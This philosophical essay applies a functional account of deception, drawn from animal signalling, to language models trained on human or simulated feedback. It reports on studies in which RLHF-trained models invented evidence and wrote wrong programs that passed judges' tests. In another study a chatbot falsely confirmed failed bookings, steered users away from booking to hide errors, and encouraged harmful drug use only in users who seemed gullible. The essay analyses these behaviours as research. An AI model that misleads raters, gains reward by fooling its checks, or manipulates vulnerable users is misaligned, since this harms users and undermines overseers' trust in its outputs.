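Deception requires a function to mislead, which separates it from error. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator also misleads the others, but it doesn't deceive them, because capuchins have alarm calls partly as a result of past calls made when there really was a predator. Two false alarms that sound the same can differ in function, depending on whether they come from a tendency to call at signs of a predator or a tendency to call when a dominant monkey has the food.

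Artiga and Paternotte discuss two sources of functions, natural selection and intention. Their example of intention is Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship, which had the function of producing a false belief because he meant it to. Developers could give a chatbot such a function in the same way. If a fraudster builds one to convince people that they owe back taxes, its messages have the function of misleading people, however it learned to write them. The case is harder when the developers wanted honest answers, because any function of misleading must then come from the training itself. The definition allows this if Garson or Shea is right that learning can create functions.

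Birch thinks the definition covers too much, at least if we combine it with a broad notion of misinformation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of anything false or lowers the probability of the truth. Suppose a shop's chatbot has only one message, "There is a problem with your payment", for both expired cards and faults at the bank. If your card has expired, the message also makes a fault at the bank more likely from your point of view, even though there isn't one. The message therefore has the function of putting you in a misinformative state, but it would be odd to call it deceptive, because it gives you as much information as a single message can.

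Birch's remedy is to ask why the receiver responds. On his account, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds to it as it does because that response is beneficial in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable. The sender's strategy must also have persisted at least partly because of the response's effects in the actual situation. A male *Photinus* firefly flies towards a flash because doing so has led males to mates, and predatory females go on flashing because he comes. The shop's customer doesn't fit this pattern, because checking the card and then calling the bank is a sensible response to either problem.

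### Results and functions

The functional account can also cover people who mislead others without intending to, although many philosophers hold that people, unlike fireflies, deceive only when they intend to. In Renaissance Venice, women used an extract of the belladonna plant to widen their pupils, because people found wide pupils beautiful. More recent research has found that people's pupils widen when they look at someone who arouses them, which may be why wide pupils are attractive. If so, the extract worked by giving a false impression of arousal. The women knew that it made them more attractive, but not that it did so by misleading people.

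On this extended account, a typical case of deception meets four conditions:

1. The behaviour has a beneficial result.
2. It brings about this result by misleading.
3. Its function is to mislead.
4. Partly because it has this function, it contributes to misleading someone.

Deception requires only that a behaviour has the function of misleading and that it actually misleads. The benefit to the deceiver explains why the behaviour exists. The hog-nosed snake, for example, plays dead, which deters predators. If it fools an animal that would never have eaten it, this is still deception, even though the snake gains nothing. Conversely, someone might see through an email about an inheritance from a distant uncle and send the "transfer fee" out of pity. The fraudster then gets his money without deceiving anyone.

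The account adopts Garson's theory of function, so conditioning can give a behaviour the function of misleading. When several effects all helped a trait to survive, the account treats the most immediate one as the function. The heart's function is therefore to beat, and the circulation of the blood is a beneficial result. Similarly, playing dead has the function of misleading, and scaring off predators is the result.

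### Does the deceiver have to benefit?

Biologists often define deception in terms of benefit instead of function. Skyrms counts misinformation as deceptive if it is sent systematically, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis still require the sender to benefit but don't require harm to the receiver. If misleading signals benefit the sender, a process such as natural selection will reinforce them, so the receiver is not misled by accident.

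Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit requirement because people sometimes tell lies that help others but harm the liar. They also imagine a monkey whose misleading alarm call protects its relatives but puts the monkey at risk. Fallis and Lewis reply that the call benefits the monkey's genes.

Fallis and Lewis require a benefit to the sender because they need something that makes the sender more likely to repeat the signal. One of their tests for this is the replicator equation, on which a signal spreads if its payoff is above average. This kind of benefit doesn't depend on well-being, so a language model can have it even though a reward does the model no good. A misleading output benefits the model in this sense if its advantage is positive, meaning that it earns more reward than expected.

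This test can disagree with Skyrms's, by which the sender benefits if she does better than she would have done if the receiver had known the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's examples, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, and she would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth, so she benefits by Skyrms's test. But in the same situation she sometimes sends another signal, which gives the receiver no information and earns her 12, raising her average to 4.5. The misleading signal earns 0.5 less than that average, so it will become rarer. A chatbot's lie could likewise earn more than an honest admission but less than a vague reply. Training would then make the lie less common, and we couldn't explain the remaining lies by the rewards they earned. The tests can also disagree in the other direction. In another of Fallis and Lewis's examples, a misleading signal earns 5 when the average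 is 2.9, so it spreads, even though the sender would have earned 10 if the receiver had known the truth.

Fallis and Lewis also hold that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Suppose that, at a certain spot, a male firefly has an 80% chance of finding no female, a 15% chance of finding a mate and a 5% chance of finding a predator. If mates and predators flash equally often, a flash rules out there being no female and leaves a 75% chance of a mate and a 25% chance of a predator. When the female is a predator, the flash has therefore raised the probability of the truth from 5% to 25%. Fallis and Lewis accepted that, once the species have reached this equilibrium, the flash deceives nobody. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose a different account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead.

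The case is simpler when a rater only has to decide whether an answer is correct, because there are just two possibilities. If a confident tone raises the rater's probability that a wrong answer is correct from 60% to 90%, the probability the rater gives to the truth falls from 40% to 10%. The rater's judgment is then less accurate by every measure of accuracy.

Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, warns against judging signals one at a time. He treats a sender and a receiver with partly different interests as joint managers of a code, and constructs a code that balances their interests exactly. One of its signals sometimes lowers the probability of the truth from 0.33 to 0.30 and gets the sender a better response than the truth would have. That makes it deceptive by Skyrms's definition, which Martínez doesn't dispute, but he finds it awkward to say that the sender is manipulating the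 receiver. Similarly, a model's confident wrong answers may be part of a way of answering that suits its users well, if they would find constant hedging useless. To decide whether misleading is the function of a model's answers, we therefore need to know how much the misleading contributed to the model's rewards, as well as how many people it misleads.

### Training on approval and training on correctness

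In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of reward using two small language models, with 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program. They earned more for accurate verdicts, and they didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after the reinforcement learning.

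Having people score every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, they used one of two reward models, trained either on people's verdicts on similar arguments or on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

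Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose, and judges accepted many more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

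The figures for wrong outputs compare the same problems before and after training, and include only those the model got wrong both times. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their effort had not dropped.

The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it made up before training was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and what it made up afterward convinced more people. The programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own tests. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong but passed 58.3% of the full set.

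Wen and colleagues then trained models on true correctness, using the answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. This time the outputs became more accurate. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. So misleading outputs had become more common because of what the approval-like rewards favoured, rather than because of reinforcement learning itself.

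At least for the questions, the comparison leaves unclear why the model trained with the correctness reward misled people less. That reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so a good argument earned nothing. As a result, the arguments were mostly unconvincing, and the judges often said they were unsure. The training had removed the reward for convincing people of falsehoods, but also the reward for convincing them of truths, and either change could be the reason.

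### Was the misleading a by-product?

One could object that the training reinforced winning approval, and that misleading was only a side effect, as the noise a heart makes is a side effect of pumping blood. On this view, the model learned to argue well because good arguments win approval, and it argues just as well when it is wrong.

The rule that a function is the most immediate effect partly settles the question. An answer shown to a human rater first changes what the rater believes, which leads to approval and then to reward. Under the rule, approval and reward are results, and the function must be something earlier. A wrong answer also usually wins approval because the rater falsely believes it, so the heart's noise, which does nothing to move blood around the body, is a poor comparison for that false belief.

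The rule is not enough to show that a function is to mislead. Applied strictly, it identifies only the most immediate effect, which for the snake's display is that the snake lies limp and for a model's output is that words appear on a screen. Even if we start counting from the rater's beliefs, we can't tell from the rule whether the function is to produce false ones. In the invented example of 1,000 confident answers, the rater approved 900 correct answers and 90 incorrect ones, and presumably believed all 990. Because 900 of those beliefs were true, it is more natural to say that the confident tone had the function of convincing the rater than that it had the function of misleading. The predatory firefly's imitation flash has no similar record of producing true beliefs, because a male that answers it never finds a mate there.

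As with the capuchins' alarm calls, we may get a clearer answer by looking at a narrower tendency, such as inventing evidence. If you trust an invented statistic, you have a false belief about the evidence even when the answer it supports is correct. So when invented evidence wins approval because someone trusts it, it wins that approval by misleading them.

Another candidate is a tendency to argue differently when the answer is wrong. A model could have this tendency only if some internal state distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones, or at least responded to something that usually goes with wrong answers. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and one kind of probe detected those programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on their own model's programs, it did no better than chance. There is therefore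 no evidence that the model could tell when it was wrong, though the failure of one method doesn't prove that it lacked such a state.

Another difficulty is that no person read these outputs during training. If the invented evidence misled anything at that stage, it misled the reward model. For Artiga and Paternotte, a state can count as misinformative if the mechanism behind it is supposed to produce it only under a certain condition, and that condition doesn't hold. The researchers used one of their reward models to score arguments as human judges would. If its high scores are supposed to go to correct answers, a high score for a wrong answer is misinformative in this sense. The human judges who came later would then be like the harmless animals that the snake happens to fool.

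The same reply doesn't work for the programs. Their reward came from two automatic tests, which don't form beliefs, true or false, about the rest of a program. Nobody was misled until the judges arrived, after training had ended. Misleading people therefore can't explain why these programs became more common, so the objection seems to be right in their case.

### A comparison that could settle it

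For the question-answering model, a further training run could separate the effect of convincing people from the effect of misleading them. Suppose raters accept 40% of the model's wrong answers at the start. In the new run, a correct answer would earn 1 if the rater approved it and 0 otherwise, as in ordinary training on approval. But every wrong answer would earn 0.4, whether or not the rater approved it.

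| Answer | Training on approval | Training on correctness | New run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, approved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, rejected | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, approved | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, rejected | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Wrong answers would initially receive the same average reward as in training on approval, but convincing ones would receive no more than unconvincing ones. This is like giving a second rat just as much food whether or not the light is on.

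If the model's wrong answers became as convincing in this run as they do in training on approval, the model would have learned to be convincing from its correct answers, and misleading people would be a by-product. If they became no more convincing than before, rewards for misleading the rater would explain the change seen in training on approval. The result could also fall in between. In one of Wen and colleagues' set-ups, judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65%. If it rose only to 59% in the new run, learning to argue for correct answers would account for 18 of the 24 percentage points, and the other 6 would have depended on rewards for misleading.

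Philosophers could disagree about whether 6 points are enough. Birch requires only that the response to the misleading signal be part of why the strategy persists, and Garson counts effects that contributed to a trait's survival. On either view, the model's way of arguing could have the function of misleading as well as informing. On a stricter view, misleading would be the function only if the tendency wouldn't have spread without it.

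Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct. If it answers confidently, the rater approves every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, so its average reward is 0.9. If it hedges, the rater approves 30% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. If the rater never accepted a confident wrong answer, confidence would still earn 0.8, compared with 0.3 for hedging. Misleading the rater therefore contributes to the success of general confidence but isn't necessary for it. A tendency to be confident only when the answer is wrong earns an average of 0.5 on those answers, compared with 0.3 for hedging, but would earn nothing if the rater couldn't be fooled. That tendency would have the function of misleading on both the lenient view and the strict one.

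### Lying about a booking

In some training, every reward for a certain claim depends on a false belief. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, and the chatbot's booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot showed almost no harmful behaviour in this setting at first, but it learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

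This resembles the firefly's flash much more closely than the 1,000 confident answers do. The bookings had failed, so true announcements of success could not have earned the rewards. It also fits Birch's account. A confirmation pleases people because it usually means they have a ticket, and here the chatbot gained from that response when there was no ticket. One weakness is that simulated users may not believe anything, but Skyrms's definition of misinformation, which was meant to apply even to bacteria, requires only that the message make a successful booking more probable from the receiver's standpoint.

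Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Both the lie and the discouragement keep the user from finding out about the error, which suggests that the rewards had favoured concealing it, and not just a cheerful or agreeable tone. The discouragement may count as deceptive too, since Artiga and Paternotte's definition includes behaviour whose function is to prevent someone from acquiring information. A more direct test would be to let users see the tool's error message during training. If the chatbot still learned to announce successful bookings, misleading the user couldn't be the explanation.

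### Choosing whom to encourage

Another of Williams and colleagues' settings looks like a case of recruitment. Users told the chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them, while others preferred sound advice. The descriptions of the first group implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and those of the second group implied that they could make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It gave very different replies to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for these traits.

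The information about users was essential because encouragement can become more common only if it depends on something that distinguishes the susceptible 2% of users from the rest. Suppose susceptible users reward encouragement with 1 and sound advice with 0, and other users do the reverse. If the chatbot couldn't tell them apart, encouraging everyone would earn an average of 0.02 and giving everyone sound advice would earn 0.98, so encouragement would disappear.

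In Dretske's terms, F is the fact that the user will reward encouragement, M is the encouragement, and C would be an internal state that carries information about F. The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. Williams and colleagues did not look for C inside the network, so no one has carried out any of the four checks for recruitment on a particular state. They could test the role of the correlation by shuffling the descriptions so that these no longer indicated how a user would rate the reply.

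This setting makes a weaker case for deception than the failed bookings do. The susceptible users may give a thumbs-up because they enjoy the support, not because they believe anything false about drugs. The chatbot would then get its result without needing to mislead, like the fraudster whose victim pays out of pity. The researchers could test this by showing users a plain statement of the risks next to each reply. If encouragement still received as many good ratings, its function would be to please these users, even if it also misled some of them.

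When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. If this reasoning is accurate, the chatbot is in some ways like the Venetian women, who did not know what their eye drops were doing. But written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produces a model's replies, and in rare cases the chatbot's reasoning was openly harmful. We can apply the functional account without settling which reasoning reflects the chatbot's real aims, because how misleading users affected its rewards is a separate question from what it intended.

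A modified version of the booking experiment could test for recruitment and deception in the same behaviour. In the original version, the error message gave the chatbot the information that the booking had failed, but the chatbot didn't need to use this information to lie, because it could announce success every time. Suppose instead that the tool worked half the time and the researchers again filtered out the lies. If the chatbot learned to ask about the weather in New York only after a failed booking, some state that indicated the failure would have to be controlling the question. And if letting users see the error message during training prevented the chatbot from learning this, that state would have gained its control because the question kept users from finding out.
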